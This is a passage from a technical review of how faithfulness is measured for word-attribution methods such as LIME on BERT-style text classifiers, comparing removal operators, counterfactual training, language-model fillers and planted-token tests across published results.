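|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 2.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| SNLI | 24 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| FEVER | 279 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
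| MultiRC | 315 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 | −5.2 | −7.4 | −10.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 | −16.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 |

A negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident with only the selected tokens than with the full text. The lowest values are on Evidence Inference, where BERT's accuracy was only 59%, so its confidence with the full text was probably low.

LIME was the best of the methods that score tokens without searching. Integrated Gradients had a comprehensiveness of 34.0 on SNLI and 16.8 on BoolQ, far below LIME's. The gradient methods may have scored lower because Hase and colleagues turned each token's vector into one score by adding up its entries, which lets positive and negative entries cancel. Averaging the entries also gave poor results in tests by Atanasova and colleagues.

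Hase and colleagues also trained a second group of models differently. Across both groups, and excluding SST-2, LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Seven of those gaps were under 3 points, and the other two, both on SNLI, were 21.5 and 11.7 points.

LIME's raw scores are a poor measure of how its faithfulness differs between tasks. Its comprehensiveness is more than twice as high on SNLI as on FEVER, but on FEVER even the local search reached only 37.7. LIME reached 93% of the local search's score on both SST-2 and SNLI, 90% on FEVER and 71% on BoolQ. On SST-2, the local search came within 0.01 points of the true optimum, so LIME's share of the optimum is also about 93%. The optimum is less certain for long documents. On FEVER, the local search was still improving when it ran out of model runs, so the optimum may be much higher than the score it found.

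### What losing to random search means

Random search is a much stronger baseline than the random scores in earlier comparisons. Random scores select one set at random, while random search tries 1,000 sets and keeps the one that does best on the measure being compared. If LIME's set is better than 99% of all sets of its size, the probability that 1,000 random draws all miss the top 1% is $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$, so random search almost always finds a better set. Even if LIME's set is better than 99.9% of the others, random search finds a better one 63% of the time.

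A search can also return a different set of tokens for each measure. In "not very good", a search for comprehensiveness would return "not" and "very", because removing them lowers the model's confidence most. A search for sufficiency would return "not" and "good", because keeping them preserves it best. LIME uses a single ranking for every measure and set size, and here it ranks "not" and "very" highest.

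LIME's kernel may explain why LIME does worse on sufficiency than on comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness removes at most half of the tokens, and LIME gives such texts most of the weight. Sufficiency also uses texts with 80, 90 and 95% of the tokens missing. If the full text has twenty tokens, these have weights of only 0.09, 0.02 and 0.008. LIME therefore fits its surrogate mostly to texts other than those used to measure sufficiency.

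The searches also used more model runs than LIME, with 1,000 for each of the four sizes, or 4,000 per measure. LIME produced its whole ranking with 996. The supplement repeats the comparison with 250 runs per size for the searches, or 1,000 per measure, and the comprehensiveness results are then quite different.

| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.4 | 55.4 | 56.1 |
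| SNLI | 82.2 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 29.1 | 25.8 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 32.3 | 28.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 38.8 | 41.9 |

With equal totals, LIME beats random search on all four datasets with long documents and the local search on three of them. On sufficiency, random search still wins on every dataset except Evidence Inference.

LIME's results relative to random search seem to depend more on text length than on the task. SNLI and FEVER both involve judging whether one text supports another, but LIME scores worse than random search on comprehensiveness for SNLI and better for FEVER. Random search's 250 tries can cover a large part of the possible token sets in a short text, but almost none of them in a long document. Random search also keeps only the best set and discards the other 249, while LIME uses every sample to estimate the score of every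 token. This helps even when LIME has only about two samples per token, as on Evidence Inference.

A search might also outscore LIME by finding odd fragments that the model happens to react to strongly. Zhou and Shah tested their own search for this by slightly shuffling its rankings at random, which should have made its high scores collapse if they came from such coincidences. The scores fell only a little faster than LIME's and stayed higher. However, when Zhou and Shah planted words whose importance they knew, the search was not consistently better than LIME at finding them.

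De Cao and co-authors raise a related objection, using a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. They showed that the model counts all the 8s and 1s, but a search for a small sufficient set can return a single 8, because that digit alone gives the same answer. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the search objective, and that anyone who can define what it means for a model to use a token could search for that instead. This is a fair defence of searching, but it means accepting that a set with ideal sufficiency may leave out tokens the model used. LIME's losses show that it misses sets with better scores, not that the tokens it selects are unimportant.

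### Why scores on incomplete texts may depend on the random seed

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and LIME's scores all depend on how the model handles incomplete texts. A normally trained SNLI model has never seen a sentence pair with 22 of its 24 tokens missing, so such an input is out of distribution. Hooker and co-authors objected in 2019 that with such inputs, one cannot tell whether performance drops because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar.

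Hase and colleagues think a stronger argument is needed. They say that when replacing tokens changes a single trained model's prediction, the replacement is clearly the cause. Asking what would have happened if the model had been trained on such inputs is a question about a different model.

Hase and colleagues argue that readers assume a token's score reflects what the model learned from its training data. For unfamiliar inputs, the training data does little to determine the output, which depends more on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and settings such as the strength of regularisation. Scores based on such outputs therefore don't reflect what readers expect, and the paper calls them "socially misaligned", a term taken from Jacovi and Goldberg.

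They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word, a removal method replaces it with BERT's mask token and records the change in probability. Suppose two models trained with different seeds both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9. "Good" then scores 0.45 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word. These probabilities are invented, but the training data wouldn't determine how the model classifies a mask token.

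Other studies suggest that removal scores can reflect something other than what a model has learned. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) cites findings that even untrained models get faithfulness scores well above those for random masking. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised LIME's comprehensiveness score on BoolQ from 0.09 to 0.73 without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs. They could do this because masked texts are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones, so a system can treat them differently.

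Hase and colleagues did not report how much a token's score varies between seeds, so their evidence for the effect is indirect. Also, someone who wants to know how a particular system reacts to missing words may not care whether the reaction comes from the data or the seed.

### Five ways to remove a token

If incomplete texts are the problem, some ways of removing tokens may cause less of it than others. Hase and colleagues compared five ways.

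| Operator | What happens to a removed token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The model cannot attend to it, and the other tokens keep their positions |
| Mask token | BERT's or RoBERTa's mask token takes its place |
| Deletion | It disappears, and the text becomes shorter |
| Zero vector | Its embedding becomes a vector of zeros |
| Marginalisation | The prediction is an average over words that a language model proposes for the gap |

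They removed the same random 20, 50 or 80% of tokens with each operator and measured how far accuracy fell. Since the tokens were the same, they attributed any difference to the operator. They ran the test on SNLI and SST-2, with ten BERT-base and ten RoBERTa-base models per dataset.

Accuracy fell least with the attention mask and the mask token. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, deletion, the standard choice for text LIME, was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa, and the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT.

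Marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator, which is surprising because it gives the model complete sentences. Part of the gap may arise because Hase and colleagues used only one random removal of each text for marginalisation, which took too much computation to repeat. For the other operators, they took the majority prediction over ten removals, which is likely to be wrong less often than a single prediction.

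Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found that the choice of operator, deletion or replacement, can reverse a conclusion about faithfulness in newer models too. They tested attention and gradient scores, not LIME or SHAP, on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. The win rate is the percentage of 50 random token sets of the same size that a method's set beats, so chance would give about 50%. For attention scores from a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86% with deletion but only 43% with replacement. On long IMDB reviews, the same model's win rate was 71% with deletion and 92% with replacement.

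Such reversals were uncommon. Switching the operator moved the attention scores across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 combinations of model and dataset. For a Qwen model on e-SNLI, the two operators gave almost identical win rates of about 77%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both operators and treating any gap between them as uncertainty.

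### Training a model on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to make incomplete texts familiar to the model by training on them, which they call counterfactual training. Every batch contains each example twice, once in full and once with only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Both copies have the same label, even when the decisive word is missing from the shorter one. They expect a well-trained model to learn how likely each label is given the tokens that remain.

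Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the operators almost disappeared. With 80% of the tokens missing, the attention mask still beat the zero vector by 2.2 points. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across the six datasets.

The explanation scores changed much more. On BoolQ, random search's comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 and LIME's fell from 52.0 to 36.3, so LIME now beat random search. On SNLI, random search's sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4 and LIME's from 20.0 to 27.1. Random search could previously find small fragments of an SNLI pair that kept the model fully confident, but after the change even the local search, whose sufficiency was 14.2, could not.

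Hase and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores were partly an artefact, because fragments that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar to it. The lower comprehensiveness scores are also consistent with a second explanation. A model trained on fragments may depend less on any particular token, so removing its top tokens would reduce its confidence less. Hase and colleagues argue that low scores are no reason to prefer the normally trained model, since its better scores may come from unintended reactions.

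With the new training, LIME still did worse than random search on comprehensiveness on the two datasets with short texts, SST-2 and SNLI, and better on the four with long documents. Hase and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base models trained in the same way only on SNLI and FEVER, where the results were similar.

Counterfactual training covers only some of the texts that the tests produce. It removes 50 to 95% of the tokens, while comprehensiveness also removes 5, 10 and 20%. The training also removes tokens at random instead of selecting them with an attribution method, which could take up to 1,000 times as many model runs. When Hase and colleagues tried something similar to that selection in the last round of training, the resulting scores were sometimes close to those of normal models.

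In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) trained RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each training batch intact and masking between 0 and 100% of the tokens in each text of the other half. They found no loss of accuracy on complete texts. They also tested normally trained models, which did worse on fully masked texts than always choosing the most common label would.

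Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked texts were still out-of-distribution when an attribution method chose the tokens to mask. They compared each model's internal activations on these texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained on masked texts passed consistently, although passing cannot prove that an input is in-distribution.

They then masked the highest-scored tokens in steps, recalculated the scores after each step and measured how much faster performance fell than with random masking. On SST-2, leave-one-out's area over random masking was 51.6 points, compared with 31.8 for Integrated Gradients and 12.2 for plain gradients. Ignoring the sign of the leave-one-out scores reduced its area to 16.6, because the test then also masked words that had counted against the prediction. The test favours leave-one-out because that method also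 scores tokens by masking them. Madsen and colleagues didn't run LIME or Kernel SHAP. They also give no scores for normally trained models, because they consider the test invalid for those, so their results don't show how much the training improved any method.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) trains the model similarly, fine-tuning it with random removals up to a set share of the input. It never removes more than that share when it evaluates an explanation.

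### Whether the test must match the model's training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this remedy a requirement by defining faithfulness to allow only alterations that training prepared the model for. According to the paper, SHAP and occlusion fail this condition on an ordinary language model. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition for masking because it was trained from the start to fill in masked tokens, and so learned to treat a mask as "no information here". Its developers use Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the starting point. But their four interpretability measures concern the model's internal concepts, so they do not test whether this makes token scores more faithful.

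Basu and Chakraborty object to fine-tuning a model in order to evaluate its explanations. In their view, *F-Fidelity* shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood incomplete inputs, while an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful for the model in use. The objection is weaker when developers train a model on masked texts before deploying it, as Madsen and colleagues propose, because they then test the same model that people use. It matters most for existing models, especially those that outsiders can access only through an interface.

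*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) corrects the outputs of such models without changing the models themselves. If hiding half the words makes a model choose one answer too often, a linear adjustment to the logits can offset this. Sridhar and colleagues fit the adjustment so that the output for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the complete input, preferably with a separate adjustment for each share of missing words. This reduced the bias for Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. LIME and SHAP then explain the corrected outputs, which are not quite those of the original model. The correction improved LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans, but the paper does not report the same test on text.

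## Replacing removed words with fluent text

Filling the gaps left by removed words lets the model read only natural sentences, without retraining it or correcting its outputs. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, motivate this with the sentence "It's a masterpiece." Suppose a sentiment classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word then lowers the probability of "positive", whether or not the word expresses sentiment. A language model could instead replace "masterpiece" with "classic" or "failure", either of which gives a grammatical sentence.

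Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give an example with a comma. A classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, so the comma looks important. Their remedy, input marginalisation, averages the output over the words that BERT proposes for the gap:

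$$v(x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w),$$

where $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is BERT's probability for word $w$ given the rest of the text, and $f$ is the classifier's output with $w$ in the gap. Putting "not" in place of the comma lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.457, but BERT considers "not" so unlikely there (0.002) that it barely affects the average. This is the operator that did worst in the comparison by Hase and colleagues.

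### What a likely filler does to the score

A likely filler may restore the meaning the method was meant to remove. Suppose BERT replaces "good" in "a good film" with "great" half the time, "good" 30% of the time and "bad" 20% of the time. If the classifier's probabilities of "positive" for the three versions are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.05, the weighted average is 0.78, so "good" scores only 0.95 − 0.78 = 0.17. If the classifier gives "a film" 0.60, deleting the word would give it a score of 0.35.

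The more predictable a word is, the lower its maximum score. If BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$, that word contributes $q f(x)$ to the average, so the drop in the classifier's probability cannot exceed $1 - q$. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT predicts "stepping" with probability 0.979, which limits the word's score to 0.021 however much the classifier relies on it. BERT's top prediction was the original word for 49% of tokens in SST sentences, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC, and its average probability for these correct predictions was above 0.8.

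The limit is looser on the log-odds scale that Kim and colleagues use. If the classifier's output is 0.999 and $q$ is 0.98, the average can fall to 0.979, a drop of 0.02 in probability but 4.4 in base-2 log-odds. Predictable words can therefore still get sizeable scores when the classifier is very confident.

Fillers can also add meaning. For the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", Harbecke and Alt's method gave "forced" a high score, while deletion and the gradient methods did not. BERT's replacements for "forced" included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and each made the classifier almost certain that the review was positive. The score for "forced" partly reflects how strongly the classifier responds to "warm", a word the review doesn't contain.

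### Replacement and deletion in leave-one-out

Kim and colleagues evaluated their method, marginalisation, by replacing the highest-scored words with words sampled from BERT and measuring the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. Over 700 SST-2 sentences, marginalisation scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for padding. They did not test plain deletion.

Pham and colleagues added that baseline and ran the test on classifiers based on BERT-base. They removed up to 20% of the tokens, deleting them in one version and replacing them with BERT's predictions in the other.

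| Dataset | What the test does to top words | Marginalisation | Leave-one-out with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Deletes them | 0.473 | **0.424** |
| SST-2 | Replaces them | **0.492** | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI | Deletes them | 0.391 | **0.251** |
| e-SNLI | Replaces them | **0.282** | 0.333 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does, which is the bias Ju and colleagues described.

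Pham and colleagues therefore also used ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-scored words from both the training and the test texts, trains a new classifier on the remaining text and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy is better because it means the removed words carried more information about the label. The table gives percentage accuracy on SST-2, averaged over five classifiers. Without removal, it was 92.6%.

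| Scores used to choose the words | Delete 10% | Delete 20% | Delete 30% | Replace 10% | Replace 20% | Replace 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Leave-one-out with deletion | 74.6 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| Marginalisation | 76.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| LIME with deletion | 75.5 | 75.3 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 70.6 |
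| LIME with BERT's fillers | 74.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 74.1 | 70.4 | 70.5 |

Leave-one-out with deletion and marginalisation perform almost equally well. Only one of the six differences between them is statistically significant, and it favours deletion (at 10%, $p = 0.037$).

Deletion also did better than marginalisation on the two remaining tests. In the first, Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer, which should change any scores that describe the classifier. On SST-2, 71% of the deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% for marginalisation. On e-SNLI the figures were 56% and 50%. The second test compared the scores with words that people had highlighted, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. On e-SNLI words that all three annotators had marked, the F1 was 0.52 for deletion and 0.46 for marginalisation.

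Fluent replacements probably help so little here because deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy only slightly, by 3.5 points on SST and 4.9 on e-SNLI. Replacing one word lowered it by 2.2 and 4.9 points.

### Replacing many words at once in LIME

LIME removes far more words, and its shortened texts lowered accuracy by 16 points on SST and 26 on e-SNLI. Pham and colleagues built a version of LIME that fills each gap with BERT's most likely word. They compared it with standard LIME on SST-2, using 1,000 samples per text, but not on e-SNLI.

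The version with fillers had lower ROAR accuracy in all six columns of the table, by 0.1 to 6.6 points. In a third version of ROAR, where a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 supplied the replacement words, the advantage was about 3 points at every level. Fillers did not improve agreement with human highlights. LIME had an F1 of 0.557 with fillers and 0.568 in its standard form.

The improvement when ROAR deletes words is the best evidence for fillers, because that test does not use BERT, which the method does. But ROAR measures which words carry information about the label, and a new classifier may use different words from the one that LIME explained. With standard LIME, accuracy also rose from 75.5% to 77.5% as ROAR deleted more words, which should not happen if accuracy measures only lost information. One possible cause is that if positive reviews lose their positive words but keep their negative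 ones, the new classifier can learn to recognise them by the words that remain. When ROAR deleted 20 or 30% of the words, leave-one-out with deletion did better than either version of LIME.

Harbecke and Alt warn that a language model's replacements may get worse as more words are removed. If half of a sentence is missing, the model may fill the gaps with text that is fluent but about something else.

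### Why grammar is a hard case for deletion

With a perfect grammar classifier, leave-one-out would give every word of a correct sentence a similarly high score, because deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical. In "The cats sleeps on the sofa", the error is in "cats" and "sleeps", but deleting either still leaves the sentence ungrammatical, so both words get a score of zero, like the rest of the sentence. LIME deletes several words at a time, so most of its samples are ungrammatical too, and the classifier's output hardly varies.

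Fillers work much better on the incorrect sentence. Likely words for "The ___ sleeps on the sofa" are "cat" and "dog", and for "The cats ___ on the sofa" they are "sleep" and "are". All of these fix the agreement error, so "cats" and "sleeps" both get high scores. Replacing "sofa" with "bed" doesn't fix it, so "sofa" scores zero. But in a correct sentence, nearly every likely filler is grammatical, so all the scores are close to zero.

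The choice between deletion and replacement should therefore matter more for grammar than for other tasks, and Harbecke and Alt's results fit this. They scored tokens for RoBERTa classifiers using both methods. The correlation between the two sets of scores within each sentence averaged 0.60 on MNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA, the grammar task. A low correlation does not show which scores are more faithful.

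### Letting a large language model write the altered texts

Newer methods use large language models to write the altered texts. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate whole sentences similar to the original. These sentences may contain new words, and the procedure ensures that they cover all the classes. But a paraphrase can change many words at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the output.

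LIME-LLM, a method from 2026, tries to avoid this by controlling each change:

1. A single prompt asks the language model for 20 altered versions of the text. Each version tests a hypothesis about which words matter, and each set of masked words produces exactly one new text.
2. Some versions fill the gap with neutral wording, such as "a sometimes quiet film" for "a sometimes tedious film". Others try to push the classifier towards a different answer, as "a sometimes thrilling film" might.
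3. The classifier scores every version.
4. A linear surrogate is fitted to the outputs, with more weight on versions that resemble the original in both wording and meaning.

The LIME-LLM paper explains the predictions of BERT-style classifiers on 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, CoLA and HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the altered texts in the main experiment. The table gives ROC-AUC, the probability that a word marked as important in the reference labels scores higher than an unmarked one, which is 0.5 by chance.

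| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on all three tasks, but on SST-2 it leads Integrated Gradients by only 0.016, which means little with 50 sentences. Integrated Gradients had a larger area under the precision-recall curve on SST-2, at 0.483 against 0.425 for LIME-LLM. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

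The results also depend on which language model writes the texts. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 3 Flash raised LIME-LLM's score from 0.578 to 0.682 on SST-2 and from 0.550 to 0.659 on HateXplain, but lowered it from 0.578 to 0.544 on CoLA.

### The reference labels measure plausibility

The reference labels record which words seem important to a reader, so the ROC-AUC scores measure plausibility. People marked the words in HateXplain. For SST-2 and CoLA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked them, and two people checked a subset. In 30 SST-2 sentences that people had also annotated, they marked only 58% of the words Claude marked.

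LIME-LLM could score well on such labels without describing the classifier accurately. Its language model selects which words to test, and is likely to select words that a reader would also consider important. If a classifier relied on the name "Eastwood", the language model might never replace it, and the explanation would miss the name while still matching the reference labels.

Claiming that the scores are faithful would require comparing them with the classifier's own behaviour. Removal tests could do this if they used several removal operators and a random baseline, and so could tests on a classifier with planted words. Randomising the classifier's weights would be especially informative for LIME-LLM, because if the same words still ranked highest, the ranking would be coming from the language model.

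### Why standard LIME scores below chance

LIME-LLM's developers attribute LIME's low scores to the nonsensical texts that deletion produces, but meaningless samples should push the scores towards 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA is well below that, which means it systematically ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores.

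The comparison may have used explanations for the wrong class. The original LIME package explains class 1 unless the user specifies otherwise. Hugging Face lists class 1 as "normal" for HateXplain, which has word annotations only for hateful and offensive posts. A slur is evidence against "normal", so it would get a negative score. For CoLA, Hugging Face lists class 1 as "acceptable", but most of the annotated sentences were unacceptable. For SST-2, class 1 is "positive", which would be the wrong class for about half of a balanced test set. That would put the average near 0.5, close to the reported 0.510.

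This explanation is inferred from the pattern of scores, but an earlier result also suggests that something went wrong. *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced the dataset, reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.747 for LIME on a BERT-base classifier. LIME-LLM's developers report 0.234 for LIME on the same dataset. The two studies used different samples, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Until someone repeats the comparison with the class set explicitly, LIME's scores on HateXplain and CoLA are poor evidence that deletion fails on these tasks.

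### Removal tests on hate speech

*HateXplain* also tests faithfulness by removing the five highest-scored tokens of each post or keeping only those. It compares LIME with attention weights for an ordinary BERT classifier and for one whose attention was trained to match the annotators' highlights.

| Classifier | Method | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
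| Ordinary BERT | LIME | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary BERT | Attention | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT trained on highlights | LIME | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT trained on highlights | Attention | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |

LIME's five tokens were almost enough to preserve the classifier's confidence, as expected when a single slur can decide the label. Without a random baseline, it is unclear how much of the comprehensiveness would remain if the five tokens were chosen arbitrarily from an average of 23. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) found that removing LIME's top tokens changed transformer classifiers' outputs more than removing those of Integrated Gradients or GlobEnc, a method that uses the model's internals, but this test again resembles how LIME works.

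Training on the highlights made LIME's scores more faithful by both measures but slightly less plausible. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for two other ways of training BERT's attention on the same highlights. One produced explanations that overlapped much more with the annotators' words (0.539 against 0.141) and had better sufficiency, but lower comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.479). The annotators agreed only moderately on which words mattered (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so even a method that matched one annotator exactly would score lower against another.

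## Tests in which the important words are known

A more direct test uses a model whose important words are known in advance. Bastings and colleagues ran such tests with BERT-base by planting tokens in three datasets: SST-2 sentences, IMDB reviews and the Wikipedia comments of the Toxicity data. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, written here as #0 and #1, that occur nowhere in the original texts. To create a planted example, they copied a text, inserted the tokens at random positions and replaced the label with the one set by their rule. An enthusiastic review could therefore be labeled "negative". These examples made each dataset 20% larger.

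They planted three kinds of rule, shown here with an invented sentence:

- **Single token.** #0 means "negative" and #1 means "positive", so "a warm #0 funny film" is negative.
- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a special context token is also present. "A warm #0 funny film" keeps its own label, positive, but becomes negative if the context token appears in it too.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present and the earlier one decides. "A #0 warm funny #1 film" is negative, and "a #1 warm funny #0 film" is positive.

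The two-token rules imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where token order matters. For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the two tokens into some ordinary examples without changing their labels, so that the model would be less likely to treat planted examples as a separate kind of text.

BERT learned all the rules. On new texts that all contained planted tokens, its accuracy averaged 99.9% over the nine combinations of dataset and rule and never fell below 99.7%, compared with 50% for models trained only on the original data. However, this test cannot show that BERT needs both tokens of a pair, because every text contained both. A model that ignored the context token and used only #0 or #1 would also score 100%.

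### LIME's results on BERT

For precision at $k$, Bastings and colleagues set $k = 1$ for the single-token rule and $k = 2$ for the other two rules. Mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked planted token. An attribution that ranks #0 first and the context token fortieth has a precision of 0.5 and a rank of 40, while a perfect attribution has a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

The table gives precision for BERT. LIME removed tokens by replacing them with BERT's unknown-word token or its mask token, or by deleting them.

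| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair | Toxicity, single | Toxicity, context | Toxicity, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, unknown-word, 100 samples | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LIME, unknown-word, 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| LIME, unknown-word, 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
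| LIME, mask, 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| LIME, deletion, 100 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| LIME, deletion, 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LIME, deletion, 3,000 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
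| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Gradient norm scores a token by the length of its gradient vector. Gradient × input here sums the entries of each token's vector, whereas the version that did well on e-SNLI and tweets used the vector's length. The Integrated Gradients row uses logits and 1,000 steps, starting from the mask token. Bastings and colleagues report random scores only for an LSTM, which splits texts into tokens differently.

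LIME handles long texts well when one token decides the label. With 3,000 samples and the unknown-word token as the replacement, its precision for the single-token rule is at least 0.98 on all three datasets. It does much worse with two-token rules, even in SST-2 sentences of about twenty tokens. When LIME deletes tokens instead of replacing them, precision for these rules is higher on the long IMDB reviews than on SST-2. Longer texts mainly increase the number of samples LIME needs.

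When words are replaced with the unknown-word token, average precision over the nine columns rises from 0.68 at 100 samples to 0.82 at 1,000, but only to 0.83 at 3,000. The way words are removed still matters at 3,000 samples, where the average is 0.78 with the mask token and 0.76 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token works best because BERT was fine-tuned on inputs that contained it but not the mask token.

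The mean ranks show how far down the missing tokens are.

| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair | Toxicity, single | Toxicity, context | Toxicity, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, unknown-word, 3,000 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 97 | 56 | 1 | 77 | 21 |
| LIME, deletion, 3,000 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 96 | 27 | 1 | 78 | 28 |
| Gradient norm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
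| Gradient × input | 17 | 17 | 24 | 106 | 214 | 189 | 33 | 88 | 69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 109 | 83 | 4 | 65 | 41 |
| Random scores | 11 | 16 | 17 | 120 | 161 | 162 | 27 | 36 | 36 |

On IMDB, LIME with the unknown-word token has a precision of 0.77 for the context rule. If it always finds at least one of the two tokens, it finds both in 54% of reviews. In the other 46%, the missing token must be at about position 209 on average to give the reported average rank of 97. Random scores place a single planted token at position 120 on average, which implies that the reviews have roughly 240 tokens. On SST-2, the same calculation puts the missing token close to last place.

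A token that ranks so low probably has a negative score, so LIME treats it as evidence against the predicted label. This could happen because the context token occurs with both labels. Suppose BERT has learned that the context token indicates "positive" unless #0 is also present. In a text with #0, the context token would then count against "negative", even though the rule requires it. Gradient norm has no sign, so it cannot rank a token low for this reason. Ranking LIME's scores by absolute value would show how much of its deficit comes from the sign.

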